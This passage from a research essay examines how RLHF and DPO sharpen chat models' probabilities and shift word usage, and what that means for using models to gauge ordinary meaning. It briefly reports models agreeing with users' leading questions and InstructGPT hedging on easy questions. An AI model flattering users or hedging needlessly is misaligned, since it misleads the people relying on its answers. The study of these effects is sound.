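| Starting probability of "yes" | After training, β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.9995 |
| 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.9998 |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.9999 |

In the first row, the starting model gives the majority's answer a probability of only 0.30, and training with a β of 0.1 makes it favor that answer. Its agreement with the majority improves, but its log loss against the same 70–30 public rises from 0.95 to 2.29.

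The same happens across many items. In log odds, the formula is

after = before + (1/β) × log odds of the raters' split.

When β is small, the second term dominates, so the items' order comes to follow the raters' while nearly every probability moves towards 0 or 1. GPT-4's answers to the insurance disputes fit this pattern, since they tracked people's judgments well but were far too extreme. This doesn't show that preference training caused the pattern, because preference data contain few questions about what words cover and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-4's starting model.

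If the starting model matched people on every item, preference training would multiply all its log odds by the same number, 1 + 1/β. Setting the temperature to that number, which is 11 when β is 0.1, would undo the change completely. In this ideal case, preference training only sharpens the model's probabilities, so the temperature test from the previous section would show no remaining gap.

If raters split evenly on a question, training wouldn't change the model's probabilities, because the reward gap is zero. But at a β of 0.1, a model that started out matching a 55–45 split would end up giving the majority answer a probability of 0.90. Most of the distortion therefore occurs with words that have a clear majority and a sizeable minority, which was the usual pattern in Martínez's legal disputes.

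### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that raters judge only the answer. In practice they compare whole replies, and someone who thinks a canoe isn't a vehicle may still prefer a clear, well-explained "yes" to a muddled "no". A reply that says the question is disputed might beat both. The reward model therefore learns from the share of raters who prefer each reply, which can be higher or lower than the share who agree with its answer.

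The reward model also has to fit the raters' choices exactly. It can't do this if developers combine several raters' votes into one label before training, as *Diverging Preferences* (2024) did with two preference datasets. A 70–30 split then enters the data as a plain win for "yes". A pair judged by only one person also enters as a plain win for the chosen answer. Widening the reward gap always improves the fit to such a pair on its own, so only the other examples or an early end to training can stop the gap at 0.85.

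Errors of this kind exaggerate the majority's view. An error in the sign of the gap is worse, because it can change the most likely answer. Suppose the starting model gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 and 70% of raters agree, but the reward model wrongly predicts that 60% of them prefer "no". With β at 1, the trained model still favours "yes", at 0.61. With β at 0.1, that probability falls to 0.04, and even a predicted majority of 53% for "no" would make "no" the more likely answer. On an evenly divided word like "canoe", where the true gap is zero, a reward error of only 0.2 at the same β would move the probability of "yes" from 0.50 to 0.88 or 0.12, depending on the error's direction.

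Reward gaps with the wrong sign could be one reason why post-trained models lost accuracy in Binz and colleagues' tests. Sharpening alone can't explain that loss. Other reward errors sharpen the probabilities of answers without reversing their order, for instance if raters favour wording that is already likely under the starting model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this bias in preference data in *Verbalized Sampling*.

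The last assumption is that training reaches the optimum. Developers often stop well before that, partly because a reward model becomes unreliable when the language model's replies differ greatly from those the reward model was fitted on. Stopping early leaves the probabilities between the starting values and those in the table. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that stopping early doesn't change the optimum itself.

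Xiao and colleagues also describe a case where a small β would do little harm because the learned reward model gets the size of the gaps wrong. If its gap were 0.085 where the true one is 0.85, dividing by a β of 0.1 would restore the right scale, and a model that started at 0.50 would end at 0.70. So β can't be judged separately from the reward model, and we can't conclude from a published value of 0.1 that a chat model gives the majority's answer 99.99% of the time.

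Amplifying majorities makes sense in ordinary chat training because when raters disagree about which reply is more helpful, some of them have made a mistake, and outvoting them improves the model. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in a widely used preference dataset and that researchers attribute much of this to random noise. Treating "vehicle" the same way would remove the answers of both the 5% of respondents who carelessly denied that cars are vehicles and the 30% who sincerely use a word differently, because the objective does not distinguish between the two groups.

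### Is the penalty or the reward to blame?

Xiao and colleagues and Slocum and colleagues both blame the KL penalty for the loss of disagreement. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues instead that the pressure comes from maximising average reward, and that the penalty only counteracts it. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that a KL penalty prevents collapse, in the sense that no answer that starts with a nonzero probability ever falls to exactly zero.

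Defenders of the penalty are right about the direction of its effect. Without it, the best policy is to give the highest-scoring reply every time, so a 51% majority of raters would be enough to make a model give the same answer every time, as Xiao and colleagues themselves show. The penalty keeps probabilities from reaching exactly zero, but they can still become very small. In the 70–30 example, "no" keeps a probability of about 1 in 11,000, so a judge who asked ten times would almost certainly never see it.

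The critics' point is that one number controls two things. The penalty can be split as

−KL(π‖π₀) = H(π) + Σ π(y) ln π₀(y),

where H is entropy, the measure of spread. The first part rewards variety. The second rewards replies that the starting model found likely. Because β multiplies both, a developer who raises it to preserve disagreement also ties the model more closely to its starting point, and one who lowers it loses both at once.

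This produces two different failures, both of which tend to be called "collapse". At a β of 0.1, the majority preference among raters outweighs everything else. At a β of 1, the starting model's probabilities still strongly affect the result. If the starting model gives "yes" a probability of only 1% and 70% of raters prefer "yes", the trained model gives it 2.3%. Xiao and colleagues use the term *preference collapse* for cases where a model virtually disregards a minority's preferences, and they concentrate on starting models that already strongly favor one answer. They found this to be common in full-length text. For random pairs of replies from Llama 2 7B, the starting model's relative probabilities were very often close to 0 or 1, while the reward model's were spread more evenly. They suggest that differences in length are responsible, since the probability of a long reply is the product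 of many token probabilities. This is much less of a problem when the choice is between "yes" and "no".

### Two proposed corrections

Xiao and colleagues asked which penalty would make a model reproduce the raters' split exactly. They showed that, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, only entropy works. Training should maximise the average of

r(y) − ln π(y),

and the solution is π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)), summed over all possible replies y′. With a reward gap of 0.85, the model says "yes" 70% of the time whatever it said before. They call this *preference matching*, and they ask for it only on questions that have no single correct answer.

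Replacing the usual penalty with an entropy term works in theory for a short list of answers but fails on open text. There are far more meaningless strings of tokens than meaningful ones, the reward model has never learned to score them, and the new objective no longer keeps the model close to one that writes normally. One trained model answered a request by repeating the word "thank". Perplexity, which measures how unpredictable the generated text is, rose from about 7 to more than 2,300 for OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta. Xiao and colleagues therefore applied the entropy term only to replies that the starting model finds reasonably likely, and kept the usual penalty for the rest.

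To test this version, the researchers generated two replies to each prompt and compared the trained model's relative probabilities for them with the reward model's. With β at 1, the mismatch fell by about 30% for Llama 2 7B (from 2.23 to 1.57) and 24% for OPT-1.3B. The paper's headline figure of 41% for OPT comes from a test with β at 0.1, where the researchers first multiplied the reward gaps by ten, making the target probabilities much more one-sided.

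The corrected models also had lower entropy than the standard ones, even though the correction is a reward for entropy. For Llama at a β of 1, entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79 at the best setting. Xiao and colleagues think the cutoff may have concentrated the model on replies that were already likely. Evidently, a model can agree more closely with a reward model without producing more varied output, and neither result shows agreement with people unless the reward model represents their preferences accurately.

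Slocum and colleagues keep both parts of the penalty but give each its own weight, α for entropy and β for closeness to the starting model. For two answers, the solution is

odds after = (odds before)^(β/α) × (raters' odds)^(1/α).

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF or DPO. If α is 1, β is 0.1 and 70% of raters prefer "yes", a model whose probability of "yes" starts at 0.30, 0.50 or 0.70 ends at 0.68, 0.70 or 0.72, respectively. The model would stay close to the raters' split while still giving normal sentences a higher probability than gibberish.

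In the experiments on Mistral 7B, quality declined as α grew, so values between ordinary DPO and full proportionality worked best. Moderate increases in α reduced calibration error on MMLU and on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The model soon became better calibrated than the instruction-tuned model it started from, with similar accuracy. Both tests have answer keys, so they don't show whether the model would report a 70–30 split among speakers over a word's meaning.

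For one-word answers, Slocum and colleagues' method has no advantage over a simple temperature setting, because in theory the retrained model has the same probabilities as the DPO model at a temperature of α/β. The method helps with longer text because it changes the odds of whole replies, whereas raising the temperature of every token soon produces nonsense. Someone who only needs a model's probability of "yes" could adjust the temperature after training, though they would need human answers to choose it.

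### Instruction tuning and checkable answers

Instruction tuning has no such built-in amplification. Its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in the training examples, so if 70% of the example replies to a question say "yes", training would teach the model to give "yes" a probability of 0.70. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Lambert's textbook, calls this behaviour *mode covering*, because the loss penalises a model for leaving out anything the examples contain. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty is *mode seeking*, because a model can do well by concentrating on some high-reward replies and ignoring others.

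But real example sets rarely contain a 70–30 split. Usually each request comes with one target reply, and if a single teacher model generated all of them and outputs "yes" 98% of the time, the new model will learn to give "yes" a probability of 0.98. The narrowing comes from the examples, so better examples could reverse it. Experiments in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) support this. Fine-tuned models could end up with too little or too much variety, depending on the model and dataset, and fine-tuning could move variety towards the target whether it started too low or too high.

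Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks uses another signal. In *Tulu 3* (2024), every successful completion earns the same reward. With a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, and β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The relative probabilities of different right answers don't change. On a question about a word, the effect would depend on the answer key. If the key accepted only "yes", a model that started with a 0.05 probability of saying "yes" would end above 0.99, regardless of how speakers divide. If it accepted both answers, the model's original split between them would stay the same.

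Some developers drop the penalty altogether at this stage, which removes even that protection. The model then earns the maximum reward whether it spreads its probability over several right answers or always gives the same one.

### Measurements at successive checkpoints

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B, whose developers release the model after every training stage. They generated 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, stories and contested topics, and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The Think line of models learns to reason in writing before answering, while the Instruct line answers directly. The RL-Zero line applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without the earlier stages.

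| Share of the base model's variety that remains | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no such stage | no such stage | 93% |

Instruction tuning caused the largest loss of variety in both of the first two lines, although the theory of preference collapse concerns the later stages. DPO reduced variety a good deal in Instruct but hardly at all in Think, which had little left. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training examples. Think learned from about 2.3 million reasoning texts by only two teacher models, while Instruct's examples came from a wider range of sources. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples, because Instruct's instruction tuning started from the Think model. That further tuning partly restored variety, from 38% to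 62%, so instruction tuning can increase variety as well as reduce it.

RL-Zero's 93% doesn't show that reinforcement learning on its own is harmless, because the RL-Zero models improved much less. They solved 50% to 61% of grade-school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think. When Instruct went through the same kind of training, its variety on those problems fell by 37% of the base model's level, the largest loss in any single stage after instruction tuning. Any correct solution would have earned the reward, but the model settled on one dominant approach.

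Part of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues measured only correct replies, the share of the loss that remained ranged from less than 10% on one programming test to 83% on a test of following instructions. On questions about values, which can't be filtered for correctness, Think's losses were among the steepest, at 78% on a set of prompts about contested topics. Turning off its written reasoning didn't restore the variety.

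Other models have lost far less variety in their answers. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 at successive stages of training on 200 questions and counted how often all the sampled answers to a question meant the same thing. This happened on no questions after instruction tuning and on one question (0.5%) after DPO and reinforcement learning. It happened on 4.0% of questions for Zephyr, which was trained with DPO on one preference dataset, and on 28.5% for Qwen3 14B. In Tülu 3, the number of distinct meanings per question fell slightly with instruction tuning and partly recovered in the later stages. Ziaei's survey results for the 70-billion-parameter version followed the same order.

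These results don't refute the formula, since they mostly concern long replies to prompts for which the raters' split is unknown, but they count against treating β as the main explanation for every chat model. A direct test would record the probability of "yes" on survey items about words before and after DPO, and have people from the rater pool answer the same items. The formula predicts that the new log odds will equal the old log odds plus 1/β times the raters' log odds. A multiplier above 1 on the old log odds would point to a reward that favours answers that were already likely. A multiplier much smaller than 1/β on the raters' log odds would mean that training stops far short of the optimum or that the reward model never learned the raters' split.

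Less varied answers also limit what people can learn by asking a model the same question repeatedly, as Judge Newsom did. On TruthfulQA, every model in Karouzos and colleagues' study was less accurate when they took the most common of its 16 answers than when they took its single most likely answer, because the models tended to converge on the misconception that the question was testing.

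## Whose usage do raters and training data teach the model?

Besides making a model surer of its answers, feedback could shift how it understands words in a particular direction. This could happen if the people giving the feedback use words differently from ordinary speakers, or if they reward something other than ordinary usage. Researchers have proposed several ways this might occur, but most of the evidence is about how models write, and much less is about how they apply words, such as what they count as a vehicle.

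### Who the raters are and what they are asked

OpenAI described the raters for InstructGPT in unusual detail. Nineteen of the roughly 40 contractors answered a survey by Ouyang and colleagues. Three-quarters of the respondents were under 35, and the largest nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi, at 22% each, followed by American, at 17%. This group would be a poor sample for a US court seeking the ordinary meaning of a word.

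OpenAI also chose contractors partly for agreeing with its researchers. Candidates ranked replies and flagged sensitive text, and the researchers looked for about 75% agreement with their own answers. The researchers then wrote the guidelines and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that InstructGPT therefore reflects the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'. Survey researchers normally try to avoid coaching respondents in this way.

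In its instructions for the final evaluations, OpenAI told raters that a helpful reply is sensitive to international usage, so "football" shouldn't mean American football. That makes sense for a product with customers in many countries, but most Americans use the word to mean American football. For borderline cases, OpenAI told raters to ask which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant, and a reply can pass that test without matching how most people use a word.

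It's unclear how much the choice of raters mattered. A second group of contractors, who had not gone through the screening, preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the first group did. But they came from the same hiring companies as the first group. Both groups also compared whole replies, so they could easily have given the same result even if they had different ideas of what "vehicle" covers.

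Newer preference data can come from quite different people. *compar:IA* (2026) describes a public site, run by the French government, that collects prompts and preferences in French. Its organisers warn that an answer's style, opening words and speed can affect votes. AI models now often supply the preferences instead, and the data then reflects the model's habits and prompt rather than the raters' habits and guidelines.

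Individual raters also disagree with one another. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of 0.241 for single raters of text, so only about a quarter of the variation in their ratings reflects shared judgments of how the texts differ. Moderate reliability would take about three raters per text, and good reliability about nine. OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons, to save money. Random disagreement mostly averages out over tens of thousands of comparisons, but a preference that most raters share does not, even if it is weak.

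### A taste for familiar text

Zhang and colleagues argue that raters share a taste for familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what they have seen before and to trust what is easy to read. To measure this in preference data, Zhang and colleagues split the reward into two parts:

reward = usefulness + α × ln π₀(reply) + noise,

where π₀ is a base model's probability for the reply, a stand-in for how typical the text is. If α is above zero, raters prefer the more typical of two equally useful replies.

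They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored replies separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared the helpfulness scores of 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness scores. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. If these weights apply on the Bradley-Terry scale from the previous section, an advantage of half a nat per token would lead raters to choose the more typical reply about 57% of the time.

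This bias would probably have little direct effect on a model's verdict about a word, and should influence the phrasing of its explanation much more. Suppose a base model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and "no" 0.3, and two 100-token replies differ only in that word. The "yes" reply's log-probability is 0.85 nats higher on that token, or 0.0085 nats per token on average. With α at 0.57, raters would choose the "yes" reply 50.1% of the time.

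The same distinction weakens the claim that this bias causes severe sharpening. Zhang and colleagues show that the bias raises the starting model's probabilities to the power 1 + α/β, which is 6.7 when α is 0.57 and β is 0.1. But they estimated α from the average log probability per token, and this formula applies it to the log probability of the whole reply. If the reward depends on the average, the power for a 100-token reply is 1 + α/(100β), or about 1.06.

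Typical text may also be better in ways that a correctness score doesn't measure. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, ran into this problem when they tried to get less predictable stories from the chat model Zephyr. They got some by raising the sampling temperature and others by choosing the less predictable of the ordinary stories. They then read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Three of the eight less predictable stories scored 2 or lower out of 5 for coherence, and all three had breaks in logic. Only one of the more predictable stories scored that low, and it read fluently but seemed to miss its prompt. Eight pairs and two readers are too few to settle the matter, but HelpSteer's raters may likewise have been rewarding coherence.

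*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) suggests another rater preference that could matter more for questions about words. It hypothesizes that raters tend to believe confident statements, and that complex language makes a writer seem knowledgeable. If so, raters could prefer a firm, technical definition of "vehicle" to a plain report that most people would include a golf cart and some wouldn't, even though the report is more informative about ordinary meaning.

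### Why do chat models say "delve"?

The influence of raters has received the most attention in word choice, because chat models are notorious for words such as "delve" and "intricate". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) took 9,853 biomedical abstracts from 2020, before chatbots were common, and cut each in half. They had the base and chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue the first half, then compared how often each version used each word.

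The chat model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and the verb "underscore" 124.9 times, compared with 4.3. The exact ratios are unreliable, since 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in a text of this size. Some increases are due to the sample, such as that of "radar", which rose because a few of the abstracts were about radar and the chat model stayed on topic.

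The chat model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and it used 813 of those more often than the human authors did in the real second halves. So post-training moved Llama away from human writing on these words. But the list contains only words whose use went up, so it doesn't show whether the chat model came closer to people on other words, such as ones the base model overused.

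Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like these words. They had Llama write hundreds of abstracts from the same keywords, removed any that contained the best-known "AI words", such as "realm", and paired the abstract that used such words most with the one that used them least. They recruited 400 participants living in the Global South, 90% of them in Africa, to resemble the workers who often label data for AI companies. The participants chose the version with more of the words 52.4% of the time.

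This result is less certain than it looks. The main test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all 4,039 ratings as independent when each participant rated up to 20 pairs. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. They report its average of 52.4% as highly significant, with a z of 33.2, but that z compares the average with zero instead of with 50%, which would mean no preference. It implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which gives a z of about 1.5 against 50% and a 95% interval of 49.3% to 55.5%, so the model's result is consistent with no preference. Juzek and Ward also excluded almost half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks.

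Even a slight preference could matter if it is real. With a β of 0.1, a 52.4% preference would multiply the odds of the favoured abstract by about 2.6. But "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, doesn't fit this explanation well. When the version with more of the listed words included "nuanced", participants chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data. They suspect that participants were reacting against a word that stood out, as people had done with "delve" in their earlier study. That study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), recruited 201 participants in India. If people have since learned to dislike the style of chatbots, a new experiment can't easily show what raters liked when they first trained the chatbots.

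The overuse of these words may also have come from instruction tuning. Juzek and Ward say instruction tuning isn't known to cause overuse, but they had no version of Llama from between instruction tuning and training on raters' preferences. If some of the example replies came from a chat model that already overused these words, instruction tuning would teach Llama to overuse them even if no rater preferred them.

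The experiment also doesn't show that raters from the Global South have different tastes from other people, because all its participants came from there. Juzek and Ward leave several explanations open, including the raters' age, their dialect and the habit of skimming unfamiliar text for words that sound competent. They note that nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before chatbots. Chat models may therefore be using words as younger people increasingly do, which would be a smaller departure from ordinary speakers than it seems. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) also observe in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* that research on the subject has mostly covered scientific English, but few ordinary speakers write texts like biomedical abstracts.

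Developers may not all push style the same way, since their models differ widely in how often they use em dashes. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays by twelve chat models. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per thousand words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09, and Meta's Llama models used none. Eight essays by people averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. Freeburg also tested the base model of Llama 3.1 8B, which used 0.49 per thousand words, so post-training removed em dashes that were already rare.

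Freeburg infers that post-training raised the rate of em dashes in OpenAI's models, but tested no OpenAI base model, so the high rate could have come from pretraining. The Llama comparison is small. If its ten essays were each about a thousand words long, the base model produced only about five em dashes. Still, together with Juzek and Ward's counts, the comparison shows that post-training can increase one mark of polished writing in a family of models and remove another. Developers can also adjust such habits directly. Freeburg cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the company had responded to users' preferences by changing how often ChatGPT uses em dashes.

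### Does the model answer as an assistant instead of a speaker?

A chat model may have learned how people use "vehicle" and still answer as a careful expert would. Survey respondents give quick judgments as speakers of the language. Post-training rewards a model for being a good assistant, and a good assistant might consult a definition, avoid overclaiming, look for the technically correct answer or agree with the user. Each habit would change answers differently, so they need separate tests.

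There is some evidence that raters teach models to be cautious. OpenAI told its contractors to reward humility about what one can know, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on easy questions. Asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it listed the factors involved and several possible outcomes, though the pumpkin would almost certainly explode. A hedge could accurately describe how people divide over a contested word, but it would make the model look less certain than people are when a clear majority agrees on the meaning.

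The evidence that post-training teaches models to use words as dictionaries define them is mixed. Reasoning models use "most" in its textbook sense, which supports this, but no one has compared them with their base models. Judge Newsom, however, found ChatGPT's definition of "landscaping" closer to ordinary usage than the dictionaries' definitions.

A model's tendency to agree with the user can affect its answer only if the question reveals what the user thinks. "A canoe is obviously a vehicle, isn't it?" reveals the user's view, unlike the neutral "Is a canoe a vehicle?" A lawyer who asks the leading question therefore has more reason to distrust a yes. Testing both forms on a base model and its chat version would show how much of this tendency post-training adds.

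Murthy, Ullman and Hu, who ran the colour-association study, also worked with other researchers to track the assistant's tact during preference training (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*). In one scene, someone has baked a cake and asks another person how it tastes. The model is told how many stars out of five that person would really give the cake and picks what they would say from eight phrases. People who try to be both kind and informative about a terrible cake often choose an indirect phrase such as "not amazing".

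Murthy and colleagues fitted these choices with an existing model of polite speech, in which the speaker weighs three goals:

P(phrase) ∝ exp[α × (ω₁ × information + ω₂ × kindness + ω₃ × impression)].

Information is how well a listener could work out the true rating from the phrase. Kindness is how good the phrase would make the listener feel. Impression is how well the phrase conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The weights ω show how much each goal matters, and α (unrelated to the familiarity weight above) shows how consistently the speaker picks the phrase that best serves these goals.

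They trained a Qwen model and a Llama model on each of two datasets, using both DPO and PPO, and estimated the weights at regular points during preference training. The datasets were HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences that emphasises harmlessness, and UltraFeedback, a set of AI-generated preferences. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. HH-RLHF led to more weight on kindness than UltraFeedback did, roughly as one would expect. But the starting model seemed to matter more than the dataset. Qwen put more weight on information throughout, and Llama more on impression, whichever dataset they learned from.

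Murthy and colleagues attribute these lasting differences to the base models and their pretraining data. But they started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through their developers' own post-training, so the differences may come from that earlier feedback instead of pretraining. The design may also understate the datasets' effect, because the reward model used for PPO had learned from parts of both datasets and the researchers trained for only one pass over each.

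The study therefore gives a reason to doubt that new raters could easily reverse a chat model's habits, but it doesn't show where those habits began. Reward models may also reflect more than raters' choices. Murthy and colleagues cite Christian and colleagues (2026), who trace biases in reward models to the pretrained models that developers build them from.

To fit the polite-speech model, the researchers also had to ask each language model what the phrases literally mean, for instance whether a speaker who gave the cake two stars thought it was "amazing". This is a question about ordinary meaning, like whether a canoe is a vehicle. A model could become more tactful without changing its answers to such questions. Comparing those answers across the stages of training, and with people's, would show whether a model's interpretation of words changes along with its choice of words.

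### Using a word and applying it

The chat model may use "nuanced" more often because it now writes "nuanced" where it used to write "subtle", which would leave its sense of the word unchanged. Or it may describe more things as nuanced, which would be a wider sense of the word. We can't tell which from Juzek and Ward's counts, or from any other measure of how often a model uses a word.

Nik Khah and Bahreini come closest to studying both sides, because they tested the same models as writers and as judges. They followed OLMo 2 7B and Zephyr from the base model through instruction tuning and DPO. Both models' stories became more predictable after post-training, with surprisal per token, as measured by a base model from the other family, falling 7% to 9% for OLMo 2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr.

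Post-training greatly changed how the models wrote, but it caused little or no matching change in which stories they judged to be better. The models read pairs of stories written by the other model family, in both orders, and the researchers recorded the probability of each answer when the models were asked which story was better. Post-training raised the preference for the more predictable story by less than one percentage point in every case. With only ten writing prompts, however, the researchers can't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

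Another result bears more directly on ordinary meaning. To check the judges, Nik Khah and Bahreini paired stories with copies that had their words shuffled. They asked the judges which was "better" and, separately, which was "more creative".

| Version | Prefers the real story when asked which is "more creative" | Prefers it when asked which is "better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, base | 95% | 100% |
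| OLMo 2, instruction-tuned | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo 2, after DPO | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo 2, final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr's base (Mistral 7B) | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, instruction-tuned | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after DPO | 40% | 98% |

The instruction-tuned Zephyr chose the scrambled words as more creative 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think the model uses "creative" to mean "unusual", whether or not the text is good. If they are right, post-training changed how the model applies an everyday word, and the change came from instruction tuning, since DPO partly reversed it. Using the model's chat template made no real difference.

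The OLMo 2 figures look similar, but those models had stopped giving usable answers to this question. They mostly answered "A" whichever text came first, so their scores are about what guessing would produce. The researchers didn't survey people on what counts as creative, but assumed they would choose the real story over the scrambled one. That is plausible, but scrambled text is an odd test of a word's ordinary meaning. On pairs of real stories, the post-trained judges' choices varied from pair to pair, so they weren't simply picking one letter.

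An experiment that links use to application would start with a model whose developer releases every stage of training, such as OLMo. Researchers could count words at each stage, as Juzek and Ward did, and choose 50 words that became more frequent and 50 similar ones that did not. For each word, they would write short descriptions of clear and doubtful cases and ask whether the word applies. They would put the same questions to each version of the model, to a sample of ordinary speakers and to people from the rater pool. Across the hundred words, they could then fit

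change in log odds of "yes" = a + b × change in log frequency.

If b is clearly positive, models tend to apply a word more widely when they use it more often, whereas if b is close to zero, they can use it more often without applying it more widely. The two human groups' answers would show whether the model had moved towards its raters, towards ordinary speakers or away from both.

A training experiment could prove that feedback on style changes meaning, which a correlation of this kind couldn't. Researchers would train two copies of one instruction-tuned model on pairs of texts with the same content, rewarding one copy for the version with more of the chosen words and the other for the version with fewer. The training would include no questions about what the words apply to. If the copies then disagreed about whether an argument is "nuanced", rewarding more or less use of a word would have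 changed what the model applies it to.

The same method could separate the effect of the raters from the effect of their guidelines. One group of raters would judge the same replies twice, first choosing the more helpful one and then the one that uses the word more like people they know would. Training a separate copy of the model on each set of choices would show how much of any shift comes from asking raters about helpfulness rather than usage.

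## Can agreement with people be restored in a chat model?

A developer can prevent some of the loss of agreement during preference training, for instance with preference matching or with the separate weight for variety that Slocum and colleagues propose. Someone who starts from a finished chat model can change the prompt, correct the answers afterwards, train the model further or go back to its base model. These remedies need very different amounts of human data, and some remove much of what makes a chat model useful.

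### Describing a person in the prompt

The easiest remedy to try is persona prompting, which means telling the model whom to imitate. Binz and colleagues tested it on Psych-201 by putting a short interview before each participant's transcript, covering age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire results where the data included them. The interview made almost no difference, with effects ranging from d = −0.02 for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct to d = 0.02 for the base Llama 3.1 70B. The benefit was just as small in developmental experiments, where age does affect behaviour. But the transcripts also contained each participant's earlier responses, which may have left little for the interview to add. Persona prompting might help more with a single question.

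Earlier studies found that personas can make the answers of a simulated population more realistic. Both findings can be right, because a simulated population can give each answer in the right proportion even if the wrong people give it. Take the invented item on which 70% of people say yes and the chat model gives "yes" a probability of 0.98. Suppose descriptions lower this probability to 0.02 for 30% of the simulated people, regardless of how those people really answered. About 69% of the simulated population would then say yes, close to the real 70%. But the model's most likely answer would be right for only 58% of individuals, down from 70%, and its log loss would rise from 1.19 to 1.65.

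Group-level gains aren't reliable either. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) asked chat models survey questions with and without an instruction to imagine belonging to a demographic group. They used Wasserstein distance to score, from 0 to 100, how well the models' answers matched the group's real answers. The instruction raised the average score for five models by 0 to 2.3 points, depending on how the researchers collected the answers. Some individual changes were much larger. On the World Values Survey, with reworded versions of each question, Claude 3.5 rose from 46.5 to 61.0, while OLMo 2 7B fell from 75.3 to 58.3.

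People's actual answers contain more information than a description, but chat models use them poorly. When Sorensen and colleagues put examples of human answers and other varied data in the prompt, instruction-tuned models were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. Examples worked normally for tasks with one correct answer. The researchers suspect that post-training gives models biases too strong for a few examples to override.

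### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues propose verbalized sampling, which means prompting a model for a distribution of answers instead of a single answer. The standard prompt requests five possible responses, each with a numerical probability. When asked "Tell me a joke about coffee", a model with concentrated answers keeps telling the same joke because that joke is the most likely reply. If the prompt requests five jokes with probabilities, the most likely reply is a varied list. Similarly, the most likely reply to "Is a canoe a vehicle?" might be "yes", while a request for both answers with probabilities might produce something like 55% and 45%.

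Verbalized sampling made poems, stories and jokes 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as ordinary prompts did. Zhang and colleagues also tested it on successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3, using a score that is higher when poems differ more in meaning. The base model scored 45.4%. With ordinary prompts, the score fell to 20.8% after instruction tuning and 10.8% after DPO. With verbalized sampling, it stayed at around 30%, so the model kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety after DPO.

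More variety doesn't necessarily mean more agreement with people. The best evidence of agreement comes from simulated conversations in which one person asks another to give money to a charity. Verbalized sampling brought the distribution of donations closer to the real one, and with it GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller Llama model fine-tuned on such conversations.

In another test, Claude 4 Sonnet named US states and gave each a probability. These probabilities came close to how often the states occur in a large collection of web text. Zhang and colleagues count this as a success because their aim is to recover what a model learned in pretraining. For ordinary meaning it is only a partial success, because what people write can differ from what they say in a survey.

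Verbalized sampling needs no human data and works with closed models. Listing several answers made the writing somewhat worse, though less so in larger models, which also gained more variety. It's unclear how much asking for probabilities helps. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), asking GPT-4o for all the answers to simple questions covered 92.8% of the valid ones within 100 answers, compared with 77.6% for the original verbalized sampling prompt. But a yes-or-no question has only two answers, so the result there depends entirely on the probabilities.

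### Correcting the answers afterwards

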